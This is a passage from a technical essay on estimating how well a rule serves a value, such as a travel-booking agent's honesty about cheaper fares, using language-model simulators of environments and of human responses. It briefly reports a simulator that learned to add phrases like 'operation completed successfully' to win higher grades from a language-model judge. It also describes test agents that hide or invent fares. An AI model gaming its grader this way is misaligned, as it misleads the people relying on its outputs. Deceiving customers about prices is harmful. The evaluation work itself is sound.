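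The score of 0.78 measures how well the rule serves the value if everyone obeys its wording, while 0.65 and 0.67 measure how well it does given how this agent responds to it. A company that can block payments in software needs the first score, but a regulator writing the same rule for hundreds of companies needs something closer to the other two.

Obeying a norm doesn't always give the higher score. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a road 10 km long with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The aim is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that keeps to the limit needs at least 40. Cutting the fine to €5 would help because more drivers would break the limit. A simulation in which everyone obeys would not show this, since the fine would never affect anyone's behaviour.

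### Why "all permitted paths, equally likely" does not work

Sierra and colleagues gave all paths equal weight, which is a problem for text even if someone first removes all the gibberish. Suppose the agent can do one helpful thing, mentioning the €180 fare, which scores +0.5, or one unhelpful thing, hiding it, which scores −0.5. The average is 0. Now list the helpful act in three ways: "there's one for €180", "you could save €60" and "another flight is cheaper". The average becomes

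$$\frac{0.5+0.5+0.5-0.5}{4}=0.25$$

The agent and the rule are the same as before. With k ways of describing the helpful act, the average is 0.5(k − 1)/(k + 1), which approaches 0.5 as k grows. Listing more ways of hiding the fare would move the average towards −0.5. A sentence has no correct number of phrasings, so an equally weighted average over permitted paths has no definite value. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem only because its rules list exactly two moves.

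A behaviour policy solves it by giving each act a probability. If the agent mentions the fare 70% of the time, the score is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2. It makes no difference whether one sentence accounts for the whole 70% or three sentences share it. The probability of a path p under norm n is then

$$P_n(p)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{d=1}^{l}\pi_n(a_d\mid s_{d-1})\;T_n(s_d\mid s_{d-1},a_d)$$

where μ is the probability of the starting situation, π_n is the behaviour policy with the norm in force, and T_n is the probability of the next state. (Each actor's choice can depend only on the part of the state that the actor sees.) Barez and Torr suggest deriving path probabilities from these same two sources, the agents' policies and the environment's dynamics. In practice, nobody has to calculate them. Sampling from the policy and the simulator produces likely paths more often than unlikely ones, so a plain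 average over the sample already has the right weights.

But a behaviour policy doesn't define what counts as one step. Suppose mentioning the fare scores +0.5 and everything else scores 0. In a conversation of five messages that mentions the fare once, the average step score is 0.1. If three searches of the fare table also count as steps, the average falls to about 0.06. The designer should fix the unit beforehand, for example as one message from either party. The end-state version avoids the problem as long as the horizon doesn't cut conversations off at different points.

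### The score belongs to the norm and the policy together

The result now depends on how the actors behave as well as on the rule. In their paper on equilibria, Montes and Sierra keep the rules of the prisoner's dilemma fixed and vary only the players' strategies. If both players always cooperate, or both always defect, the degree of alignment with equality is +1, the highest possible score. If one always cooperates and the other always defects, Montes and Sierra's formula gives −1, the lowest possible score.

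The behaviour policy can also reverse the ranking of two norms. Sierra and colleagues' demonstration includes a reading of equality that tracks only alpha's personal gain. Under that reading, the fixed tax ranks above the incremental tax when alpha always cooperates and beta plays at random, because alpha's only winning result pays 4 under the fixed tax and 3 under the incremental tax. When beta always defects and alpha plays at random, the incremental tax ranks higher, because alpha's only winning result then pays 2 under the fixed tax and 3 under the incremental tax.

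The booking agent's half of the policy is easy to obtain, because the agent is software and the company can run it directly instead of modeling it. The customers' half is harder, because another language model has to play them, and it may not react as real customers would.

Data collected to train a simulator are usually a poor source for the policy. Gao and colleagues gathered theirs from expert play, random wandering, deliberate failures and other behaviours. Such a mixture exposes a simulator to many situations, but its proportions reflect the researchers' choices, so averaging over the data would not show how a norm works with any real population.

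Anyone who publishes a score should therefore report the agent's model and version, its instructions, its sampling settings and the model that plays the customers. The baseline should use the same setup, apart from the rule and its enforcement. If the company switches models, the old score no longer applies.

### Choosing where the conversations start

A starting situation for the booking agent includes the customer's first message, the fare table at that moment and any hidden facts about the customer. Past requests are a good source if the company also kept the fares, because without the fares nobody can tell whether the rule applied.

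The score depends heavily on the proportion of relevant cases. Suppose a cheaper fare exists for only 20% of requests. With the rule in the agent's instructions, the relative alignment is +0.24 for those requests, but only 0.2 × 0.24 = +0.048 for all requests if the rule has no effect on the others. The first figure measures how well the rule works where it applies, and the second measures how much it would change the company's honesty overall. Sampling the two groups separately and weighting the results is more efficient than drawing requests at random and hoping for enough relevant ones.

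The other 80% still need some sampling. An agent instructed to mention cheaper fares might invent one, or suggest a flight that doesn't take suitcases. If this lowered honesty by just 0.03 in those conversations, the overall gain would fall from 0.048 to 0.024.

Paths also have to start early enough for the rule to prevent a false claim, for example at the customer's first message. If every simulated conversation begins after the agent has falsely claimed that €240 is the lowest fare, the claim is present with and without the rule, and the rule can only prompt a correction.

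Even in the prisoner's dilemma, alpha's starting total can determine whether the tax rules can be ranked. The score for personal gain divides each win by the new total, so if alpha starts with nothing, a first win scores 1 whether it pays 6, 4 or 3. When alpha always cooperates, later scores don't depend on the size of the payoff either, so the three tax rules tie exactly. If alpha starts with 12, a first win of 6 scores 0.33, a win of 4 scores 0.25 and a win of 3 scores 0.20. Sierra and colleagues report a strict ranking when alpha always cooperates, with no tax first and the incremental tax last, but they don't state the starting totals. An exact calculation gives that ranking only if alpha starts with some money.

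### The estimation loop

With these choices made, the procedure for the end-state version is as follows:

1. Draw a starting situation: a customer's request, a fare table and the customer's hidden circumstances.
2. Put the norm in force by blocking the payment command, adding the rule to the agent's instructions, or adding the rule along with detection and penalties.
3. Let the actor whose turn it is choose an action according to the behaviour policy, using only what that actor can see.
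4. Produce the next state. Code updates the booking and the payment, and a language model supplies whatever the code can't determine.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the path reaches the horizon. If the conversation finishes early, keep its last state unchanged until then.
6. Give the judge the last state, including the hidden facts, and record its honesty score. For the step version, score every transition instead.
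7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for the chosen number of paths and average the scores, weighting the groups if the sample contains more relevant cases than real life does.
8. Run the same starting situations again without the norm, keeping everything else the same, and average those scores in the same way.
9. Subtract the baseline average from the average under the norm to get the relative alignment.

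## Sampling paths with a language model and checking them against real environments

In step 4 of the estimation loop, a language model simulates whatever code can't work out, such as how an airline's help desk will answer a refund request or which fares a search would return for a route whose fares aren't stored. The quality of the simulation depends on fidelity, which is how closely the simulated transitions match the real ones, and action sensitivity, which is whether the predictions change correctly when the actions change. Researchers have measured action sensitivity much less often, but it matters more here because relative alignment compares two courses of action.

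The evidence comes from games, software tools and business simulations, where a program can show what would really have happened. No program can do this for human replies, which also raise other problems.

### How a language model produces the next state

The simplest simulator is an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), builds these instructions from five parts: a description of the task, the available actions, the starting state, some example exchanges, and any special conditions to simulate. The history and the latest action follow, and the model writes what the environment would return. For the booking agent, the starting state would include the fare table, and a special condition might be that one airline's website is down.

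Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights on recorded transitions, training it to predict the real environment's response from the history and an action. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with 40,000 recorded episodes for each of three text games and 70,000 for a simulated online shop. The Qwen Team used more than ten million episodes from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps.

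Most language models write from left to right, which is awkward when a later field determines an earlier one. For example, a booking confirmation might give the total price before the luggage fee included in it. A masked diffusion model starts with every word hidden and fills them in over several passes, in any order, so it can generate the fee before the total. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, fine-tuned both types of model on about 239,000 recorded episodes from nine environments. On held-out episodes from the same environments, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.805 for word overlap with the real responses, while a left-to-right model more than four times its size scored 0.630.

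A simulator can also be an ordinary program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) uses code to imitate the tools of real personal apps, including their specific error messages. Its simulated responses were roughly three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline that tended to return generic errors.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) combines the two approaches. A language model still writes the response, but first it reads a workspace containing the stored state of the episode and a set of transition rules reconstructed from real recordings. This helps when the state is large, because a fixed prompt may leave out the evidence that determines what happens next (*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, 2026).

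### One step at a time, or the whole path at once

There are three ways to get from a starting state s₀ to the state after k actions. Recursive rollout feeds each predicted state back in to predict the next:

$$\hat{s}_j=f(\hat{s}_{j-1},a_j),\qquad j=1,\dots,k$$

Direct prediction takes the whole list of actions and jumps to the end:

$$\hat{s}_k=g(s_0,a_1,\dots,a_k)$$

The sparse-edit method also takes the whole list, but the model outputs one small set of changes per action, and code applies them in order:

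$$(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k)=h(s_0,a_1,\dots,a_k),\qquad \hat{s}_k=s_0\oplus\Delta_1\oplus\dots\oplus\Delta_k$$

Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 work on text states introduced these edits, compared all three on CEO-Bench, a simulated company. Each step is one week, in which the chief executive sets prices, capacity and two budgets. The score is 100 minus the average percentage error on four figures: cash, individual subscribers, business seats and open issues. (The error on each figure can't exceed 100%.)

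| | 1 week ahead | 5 weeks ahead | 10 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known figures | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with instructions | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuned, recursive | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuned, direct | 92.3 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| Fine-tuned, sparse edits | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

The fine-tuned simulators all start from the same small model, Qwen3-4B, so a small fine-tuned model can beat a much larger general model in the environment it was trained on. Sparse edits outperform recursion partly because of extra training. When both methods had the same training, sparse edits scored 3.1 points higher on average.

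Recursive simulation is vulnerable to errors because a mistake in one state becomes part of the input for every later state. To test this, the researchers falsely stated in the starting state that the company was losing $5,000 a week. On average over the ten horizons, the recursive simulator's score fell by 11.1 points and the sparse-edit simulator's by 1.7. A false fact irrelevant to the four figures had almost no effect on either. Training also explains some of the sparse-edit simulator's robustness, since an earlier version lost 5.4 points.

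Direct prediction and one-call edits, the two alternatives to recursion, have a serious drawback for estimating alignment because they need the full list of actions in advance. They suit fixed plans, such as a schedule of price changes that a company has already announced. Live agents need recursion because their actions depend on what happens along the way. A booking agent, for example, decides what to write after reading the customer's last message, so nobody can list its actions before the conversation. The best compromise is probably to go one step at a time but have the model output only edits, although a wrong edit would still persist.

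### Accuracy from GPT-4 to GPT-6

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on 31 small text games. They gave GPT-4 the complete current state, an action and usually the game's rules, and asked it for the complete next state. When the action changed something, GPT-4 got at best 59.9% of next states entirely right. It did better on direct effects, such as a tap turning on (up to 77.1%), than on consequences that follow by themselves, such as the cup under the tap filling with water (up to 49.7%).

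Li and colleagues tested newer models in five environments. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of model responses that exactly matched the real environment's response.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
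| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | not tested |

Exact matching is too strict for the last environment, where many different responses would be acceptable. Still, fine-tuning nearly solves the environments with few objects and fixed rules, and it helps a lot in the others without solving them.

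The consistency ratio tests whole episodes. An agent first does a task in the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 0.96 in ALFWorld means that plans made in the simulator succeed almost as often as plans made in the real environment.

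WebShop does worse mainly because the simulator has to invent search results, and the invented products differ from those in the real shop. Li and colleagues started the simulated episodes from real search results instead, which raised the ratio for the agent GPT-4o from 56% to nearly 100%. Web search was also harder to simulate than calls to software tools in the Qwen Team's benchmark, which compares simulated responses with real ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The best score was 37.8 for web search and 70.1 for tool calls. A booking simulation should therefore use stored results of real fare searches wherever possible, rather than fares made up by a language model.

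*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large comparison and includes models from autumn 2026. It tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks from programming, business software, games, science and dialogue. In each task, the model sees a history and a final action, and has to predict the environment's response. GPT-6 Astra solved 49.6%, Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%, and no model solved 631 of the tasks. Two models built as simulators solved only 14.5% and 5.2%. Many of the tasks depend on events hundreds of turns earlier, and one wrong value anywhere in a response counts as failure, so these lower scores don't show that simulators have got worse since GPT-4's 59.9%.

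The 20 models succeeded less often when an action's effects reached further. They averaged 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things it named, and 5.1% when it also changed things it didn't name. Almost all tasks in the last group are very long audits, so length and difficulty may explain much of the drop. Still, GPT-4 also had more trouble with indirect effects in 2024. Norms often work indirectly. For example, a rule about mentioning cheaper fares can change refunds, complaints and repeat bookings, none of which the rule names.

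*GlobeBench* reports a failure in a game that limited how many items a player could craft. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the player's next attempt to craft an item would succeed, but the real game rejected it because earlier turns had used up the limit. The prediction looks plausible to anyone who has forgotten the limit, which the game had set eleven turns earlier. If we used such a simulator to estimate how well that norm serves fairness, it would produce paths in which the limit didn't apply, with no sign of the error. Code should therefore enforce any norm that makes some actions impossible.

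### Why one-step errors don't simply multiply

Wang, Todd and colleagues used their result to estimate accuracy over longer paths by multiplying the accuracy of each step. If each step is right 59.9% of the time, ten steps in a row are right 0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time. By the same calculation, a simulator that is right on 90% of steps would produce a correct ten-step path only 35% of the time.

Multiplying in this way assumes that mistakes are spread evenly and independently, which they rarely are. Suppose half of all bookings are routine and the simulator gets every step of them right, while the other half are unusual and it gets each step right only 20% of the time. The average accuracy per step is 60%, so multiplying over ten steps gives an estimate of 0.6% of bookings entirely correct. The true figure is 50%, because every routine booking is entirely correct.

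The calculation also assumes that every mistake matters and is never corrected. But a wrong confirmation number makes a state "incorrect" without affecting honesty, and the next fare search may replace a wrong price with the right one. In Li and colleagues' TextWorld results, the one-step accuracy of 70.6% compounds to 3% over ten steps, but the consistency ratio was 0.92. Part of this gap arises because exact matching rejects correct states that are worded differently.

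One-step tests can also overstate how well a simulator does over many steps. They always start from a true history, whereas each step of a rollout starts from the simulator's own earlier output, which may contain things that never occur in reality. Deshpande's diffusion model, for example, tended to keep returning errors after any tool call had failed. Its pass rate on automatic checks of the state fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25, and the left-to-right model's fell from 96.1% to 89.4%. These declines are modest, but nobody could have calculated them from one-step accuracy, so the only reliable way to measure how a simulator does over many steps is to run it for that many.

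### Accurate on average and blind to the norm

In the invented figures for the booking agent, honesty averages 0.41 without the rule and 0.65 with the rule in the agent's instructions, so the relative alignment is +0.24. Suppose one simulator produces 0.53 in both cases. It is off by only 0.12 each time, but its relative alignment is 0. A second simulator produces 0.21 and 0.45, which are both 0.20 too low, but its relative alignment is still +0.24.

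The simulator with the larger errors gives the right answer, because errors that are the same with and without the norm cancel in the subtraction. *WhatIf* (2026), on robots that handle objects, uses this cancellation deliberately. It starts from the observed outcome of one action and predicts only how another action would have changed it.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, lists sensitivity to interventions among four abilities that distinguish a simulator from a mere predictor. The usual tests barely measure this sensitivity. In the CEO-Bench table, repeating last week's figures scores 90.1 for one week ahead, only 2.6 points below GPT-5.2, even though this method ignores the chief executive's decisions. It scores well because most of the company stays the same from week to week, just as most of a conversation stays the same from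 turn to turn. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) criticizes researchers more generally for judging these models by the states they predict, when the models' purpose is to respond to actions.

Li and colleagues' table for SciWorld can be used to work out that a simulator with a fairly accurate average success rate can still misestimate the difference between two agents. Averaged over seven agents, the success rate was 45.4% in the real environment and 42.1% in the fine-tuned Qwen simulator. But in the real environment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 66.0% of tasks and GPT-4 Turbo in 36.8%, a lead of 29 points for Claude. In the simulator, Claude's lead disappeared, with Claude succeeding in 45.6% of tasks and GPT-4 Turbo in 50.0%. In a simulator that Li and colleagues built from a Llama model, Claude led by 6 points. If these had been one agent with a norm and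 the same agent without it, both simulators would have given a badly wrong estimate of the norm's effect.

#### The branching test

Wang and colleagues designed a test of action sensitivity for their 2026 simulators. They took 60 simulated companies and continued each one in three ways from the same history: aggressive growth, cost cutting, and no particular steering. A simulator received the shared history and the decisions from one branch, and had to predict that branch's outcome. The prediction should be closer to that outcome than to the outcomes of the other two branches.

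Counting how often this happened was uninformative. Every model passed in 57% to 65% of cases, including one that never saw the decisions, because the outcomes of different branches are often close together. The researchers therefore calculated a margin, which is the prediction's score against its own branch minus its average score against the other two. They then subtracted the margin of Chronos-2, a forecasting model that gives the same prediction for all three branches. The sparse-edit simulator had a statistically significant median adjusted margin of +0.024. A version of Chronos-2 that could see the decisions got 0.000. Two fine-tuned language models that worked from the raw history, one recursive and one direct, got −0.040 and −0.036.

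A model that ignores the decisions can have a positive or negative median, so the medians don't show that the last two respond to decisions in the wrong direction. Suppose two branches end with $800,000 in cash and the third with $250,000, that cash is the only figure scored, and that the reference model forecasts $850,000 for all three. A model that forecasts $800,000 for every branch then has adjusted margins of +0.03, +0.03 and −0.06, with a median of +0.03. A model that forecasts $600,000 for every branch has a median of −0.09. For any model that makes the same forecast for every branch, the three margins add up to zero, so a mean would have given the correct answer, 0. By itself, even the +0.024 is therefore weak evidence.

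A second test in the same paper is more convincing, and shows that the simulator responds to actions, but weakly. The researchers gave the simulator the decisions from the wrong branch and measured how much worse it predicted the right one. A simulator that ignores decisions would score exactly 0, and a perfect prediction would score 1. The sparse-edit simulator scored +0.0056, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001). In many cases, the wrong decisions did not change the score at all.

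One company in the paper shows how a weak response would distort an estimate. After ten weeks, its actual cash was $806,608 without steering and $250,289 under aggressive growth, a difference of about $556,000. The simulator predicted $805,080 and $595,300, a difference of about $210,000, which is in the right direction but only 38% of the true size. Multiplying every estimate by the same correction factor would not fix this, because the simulator was much closer for cost cutting. It predicted that cost cutting would leave the company $1,023 richer than no steering, which is 86% of the true gain of $1,195.

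Average accuracy showed almost none of this. An earlier version of the sparse-edit simulator, trained without rewards for getting the intermediate weeks right, averaged 86.6 on the ordinary benchmark, close to the final version's 87.4, but its adjusted margin was 0.000. The researchers didn't run the branching test on GPT-5.2, and *GlobeBench* doesn't compare whole courses of action, so how strongly a model such as GPT-6 Astra would respond is still unknown.

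#### The norm takes the agent into unfamiliar territory

Errors cancel only if they are similar with and without the norm, and they probably won't be. If the travel company trains a simulator on its past conversations, which all come from an agent without the rule, the simulator will be most accurate on the baseline. Under the rule, the agent does things that are rare in those conversations, such as talking a customer out of an expensive fare, so the simulator has little data for predicting what follows.

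Several results suggest this is a real danger. Li and colleagues trained their simulators on the behaviour of GPT-4o, and the consistency ratios were often much lower for weaker agents, which make moves that GPT-4o wouldn't. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini in WebShop was 0.16. *MLE-World* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning experiments, keeps failed runs in its training data because simulators trained only on clean runs are least accurate on faulty programs.

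More varied training data help with some agents but not others. When the SciWorld simulator was trained on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o alone, its ratio for GPT-4o-mini was 0.49. When it was trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, that ratio rose to 0.81. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the four, fell from 0.87 to 0.75. The company could vary its own data by recording some conversations in which the agent has the rule, some in which it has a different rule, and some in which it breaks the rule on purpose.

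### Getting the frequencies right

The degree of alignment is an average over paths, so a simulator has to produce each outcome about as often as it really occurs. Exact-match accuracy can favor a simulator that fails to do this. Suppose an airline's help desk grants 70% of refund requests, and nobody can predict from a request whether it will be granted. A simulator that always writes "granted" matches the real outcome 70% of the time. One that writes "granted" at random 70% of the time has the right frequencies but matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Choosing the first simulator for its higher accuracy would give a value such as fairness to customers too high a score.

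Deshpande used MAUVE, which compares the overall spread of simulated texts with that of real ones, instead of exact matching. On held-out episodes, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model scored 0.982 out of 1, and the best left-to-right model scored 0.932. The diffusion model's responses were also more varied. Variety alone isn't enough, however, since a simulated help desk that grants refunds half the time is more varied than the real one but still wrong. When an outcome matters for the value, the safest check is to count how often it occurs in the simulated and real episodes.

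### A procedure for checking a simulator

The check below uses the booking agent and assumes the company has a test copy of its booking system that it can reset to any earlier state.

1. **List the facts that the value depends on.** For honesty, these include the cheapest fare that meets the request, what the agent said about it, and whether the customer had paid by then. Score the simulator on these facts separately from everything else. *MemWM* (2026) likewise compares facts instead of wording, because a fluent state can hide a wrong one. The Qwen Team requires an exact match for anything that the history determines, but accepts any plausible value for details such as timestamps. A confirmation number can go in the second group, but a fare can't.

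2. **Compare facts with code wherever possible.** A language model that grades the simulator is open to flattery. During training, the Qwen Team's simulator learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its output, which raised its grades without making it more accurate.

3. **Run the test system with and without the norm from the same starting states.** *MCP-Persona* reconstructs the exact state before each recorded action, so that any difference in the responses comes from the tools themselves. Then make sure that the two real branches differ in the facts from step 1. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026), on a simple two-dimensional environment, found that the environment and the way of observing it had already removed much of the difference between actions before the model made any prediction. If the real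 branches look the same, the test says nothing about the simulator.

4. **Simulate both branches with the same hidden facts.** If the customer has a tight budget in one branch and not in the other, the comparison no longer isolates the rule, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns. Then compare the simulated effect with the real one:

$$R=\frac{\text{simulated score with the norm}-\text{simulated score without it}}{\text{real score with the norm}-\text{real score without it}}$$

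R is 1 when the simulated effect of the norm matches the real one, 0 when the simulator shows no effect, and negative when the simulated effect is in the wrong direction. If the real effect is +0.24 and the simulated one is +0.09, R is 0.09/0.24, or about 0.38. It helps to calculate R separately for several kinds of request, because a simulator can have a good average even if it overstates the effect for some kinds and shows none for others.

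5. **Swap the actions.** Give the simulator the agent's messages from the branch with the norm, but score its prediction against the real outcome of the branch without it. If the score is as good as with the right messages, the simulator isn't using them. This takes no extra runs of the test system.

6. **Test behaviour that the training data lack.** Include an agent that hides the cheaper fare, one that invents a fare, and a weaker model that misunderstands the request. Report the accuracy with and without the norm separately, since a simulator that is accurate only for the baseline will distort the comparison.

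7. **Run paths at full length and plant an error.** Let the simulator work from its own earlier states for as many steps as the real estimate will use. In some runs, insert a false fact that matters, for example that the €180 fare has sold out, and see how long it affects the honesty score. If the effect lasts, refresh the state with real search results every few steps.

8. **Count the outcomes.** Repeat the same starting state many times and compare how often customers pay, cancel or get a refund with the real frequencies.

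Each of these tests should include two simple baselines, a simulator that repeats the last state and one that isn't given the norm or the actions. A language model that can't clearly outperform both adds nothing to an estimate of relative alignment.

When a simulator passes most of the steps but fails the fourth, sampling more paths won't help, because the estimated difference will become more precise but stay wrong. The company should move the transitions that the rule affects into code, or run them on the test system, and keep the language model for the rest.

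A live forum has no test copy, so its owners can't rerun a thread under a different rule. They can, however, apply the rule they are testing to a random half of new threads for a few weeks and use the average difference between the two halves in place of the real effect in step 4. This average doesn't test the simulator's prediction for any single thread.

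## Whether simulated people respond to a rule as real people would

Most norms work through people's reactions. A rule that requires forum reviewers to disclose payments, for example, affects both what reviewers write and how much readers trust them. A language model has to simulate these people, and the norm's score depends on how accurately it simulates them.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models of past behaviour may fail when used to judge new policies, because people choose how to act partly in response to the rules in force. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) quotes his claim that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) extends the worry to any statistical model of economic behaviour.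 A language model trained on old forum threads is open to the same objection.

Suppose a forum's archive shows that readers trust reviewers who disclose a payment more than those who don't mention one. Disclosure was voluntary, so it was a sign of honesty. If a rule makes it compulsory, it no longer separates honest reviewers from dishonest ones, and readers may see only an admission of bias. A simulator trained on the archive would still predict more trust in reviewers who disclose, so it could overstate how much the rule raises trust even if it reproduced every old thread.

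The problem is smaller when the change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites an argument by Leeper and Zha that old patterns remain usable if a policy change is so modest that the public takes a long time to notice it. That might cover a slight rewording of a forum's rules, but not a new rule with penalties, which the owners want everyone to notice.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes a good case that the critique applies less to language models because they can reason about changed conditions instead of following fixed behavioural rules. Their training data also describes many rule changes, from smoking bans to new moderation policies, so a "new" rule may resemble several of those. If the owners only want to know whether a rule would help, the simulation needs to predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

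*On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) relies on this kind of flexibility in a pandemic model whose simulated people decide, for example, whether to isolate. The model forecast infections and unemployment well, but accurate forecasts of a pandemic that happened don't show how people would respond to a policy nobody tried.

### Simulated and real treatment effects

Randomised experiments offer a better test. A treatment effect is the average outcome with an intervention minus the average without it, which is the same kind of difference as relative alignment. Researchers can give simulated people the materials from a real experiment and compare the simulated effect with the real one.

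*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, compared the effects found in 70 US survey experiments with the effects found when GPT-4 simulated the respondents. The experiments covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters' predictions. A later version, published in *Nature*, found that the correlation stayed high for experiments that became public only after the model's training data ended, so memory can't be the whole explanation. But the simulated effects were systematically too large.

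Other comparisons show a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment, but the sizes varied by model. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but trouble with those involving social norms. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter for norms because a rule can affect newcomers and regulars differently.

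People on a forum also influence one another. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated foreign-policy experiments in which people discussed a decision as equals or advised a leader. The simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly in five of six group comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

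A high correlation between simulated and real effects across many experiments is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate for any single rule. A simulation that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1. Survey experiments also suit language models unusually well because participants read a text and give an answer, whereas a norm has to change what people do.

#### Two vaccination trials

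*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of behaviour. It used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate two field trials of ways to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Administrative records showed who actually got vaccinated.

The study came closest to the case of a new norm when it had models predict the effects of interventions from a trial they hadn't trained on. The models had been fine-tuned on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four fine-tuned models put the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, came close with 4.2. But that matches the estimate in the published trial, which GPT-4o may have seen in training, and a forum's new rule would have no published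 result for a model to recall.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. This made the predicted vaccination rates much more accurate, but the predicted effects also reflected chance features of the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and models trained on the pilot predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, a small cash payment raised vaccination by 22.4 points in the pilot and 13.3 among the remaining participants, but the models predicted only 1.8 to 6.6. They had associated much of the effect with the names of the pilot villages and predicted little of it for other villages.

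The models didn't reliably predict the direction of effects either. Those trained on the pilot alone got the sign right in 7 of 12 comparisons in Ghana and 8 of 20 in Sweden. Most of the Swedish effects were close to zero, so their signs may be chance. Overall, the models' errors were no easier to distinguish from noise than those of a forecast of no effect. Larger trials might reveal some skill that these two were too small to detect, but these two give no support to the claim that models can predict how people respond to a new intervention.

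Asking a language model to forecast a rule's effect directly may work better than simulating the people. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their trials, and found that the models forecast the sizes of the effects with small errors. A direct forecast needs no paths, so checking a simulation against one takes little compute. If the direct forecast and the simulated forum differ on whether a rule helps, the owners shouldn't trust either without more evidence.

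#### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

The simulation whose people seem most real can be a poor choice, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows why. Li and Ji simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 climate-related interventions. Three small models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policies, and actions, on scales from 0 to 100.

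The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as accurate as two simple regressions, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that best reproduced people's answers, using only the control group, which is all a forum has before it introduces a rule. The best prompt gave each model examples from similar respondents, but it made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For actions, Claude 3 Haiku's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which asked the models to reason from a psychological theory, made the estimated effects more accurate in eight of nine cases, but it would not have been chosen based on how well it reproduced the control group's answers.

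The simulated people also acted on their beliefs far more consistently than real people do. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11 among the real participants, 0.39 in the basic simulation, and 0.75 with the prompt that gave the best effects. A simulated reviewer who agrees that disclosure is important will therefore probably disclose, even though a real reviewer who agrees may not. This would usually make the score too high for a norm that relies on persuasion.

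The evidence so far partly supports the reply to Lucas. Simulated people often respond in the same direction as real people in survey experiments, and sometimes in group discussions, but there is much less support for this when the outcome is behaviour. Most of these tests used GPT-4o or other models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

### What happened to published social simulations

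Most simulations of communities have not been tested this way. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out that concerns about whether simulated societies have any empirical basis long limited their use in social science, and that language models have revived those concerns.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) checked 576 studies from 350 papers against the six requirements that make up its name. Agents should have varied *profiles*, *interact* with one another and keep *memories*. The experimenter should exert *minimal control* over the agents' behaviour, keep them *unaware* of what the experiment is about, and compare the results with *real* human data. Only 14 of the studies met all six requirements.

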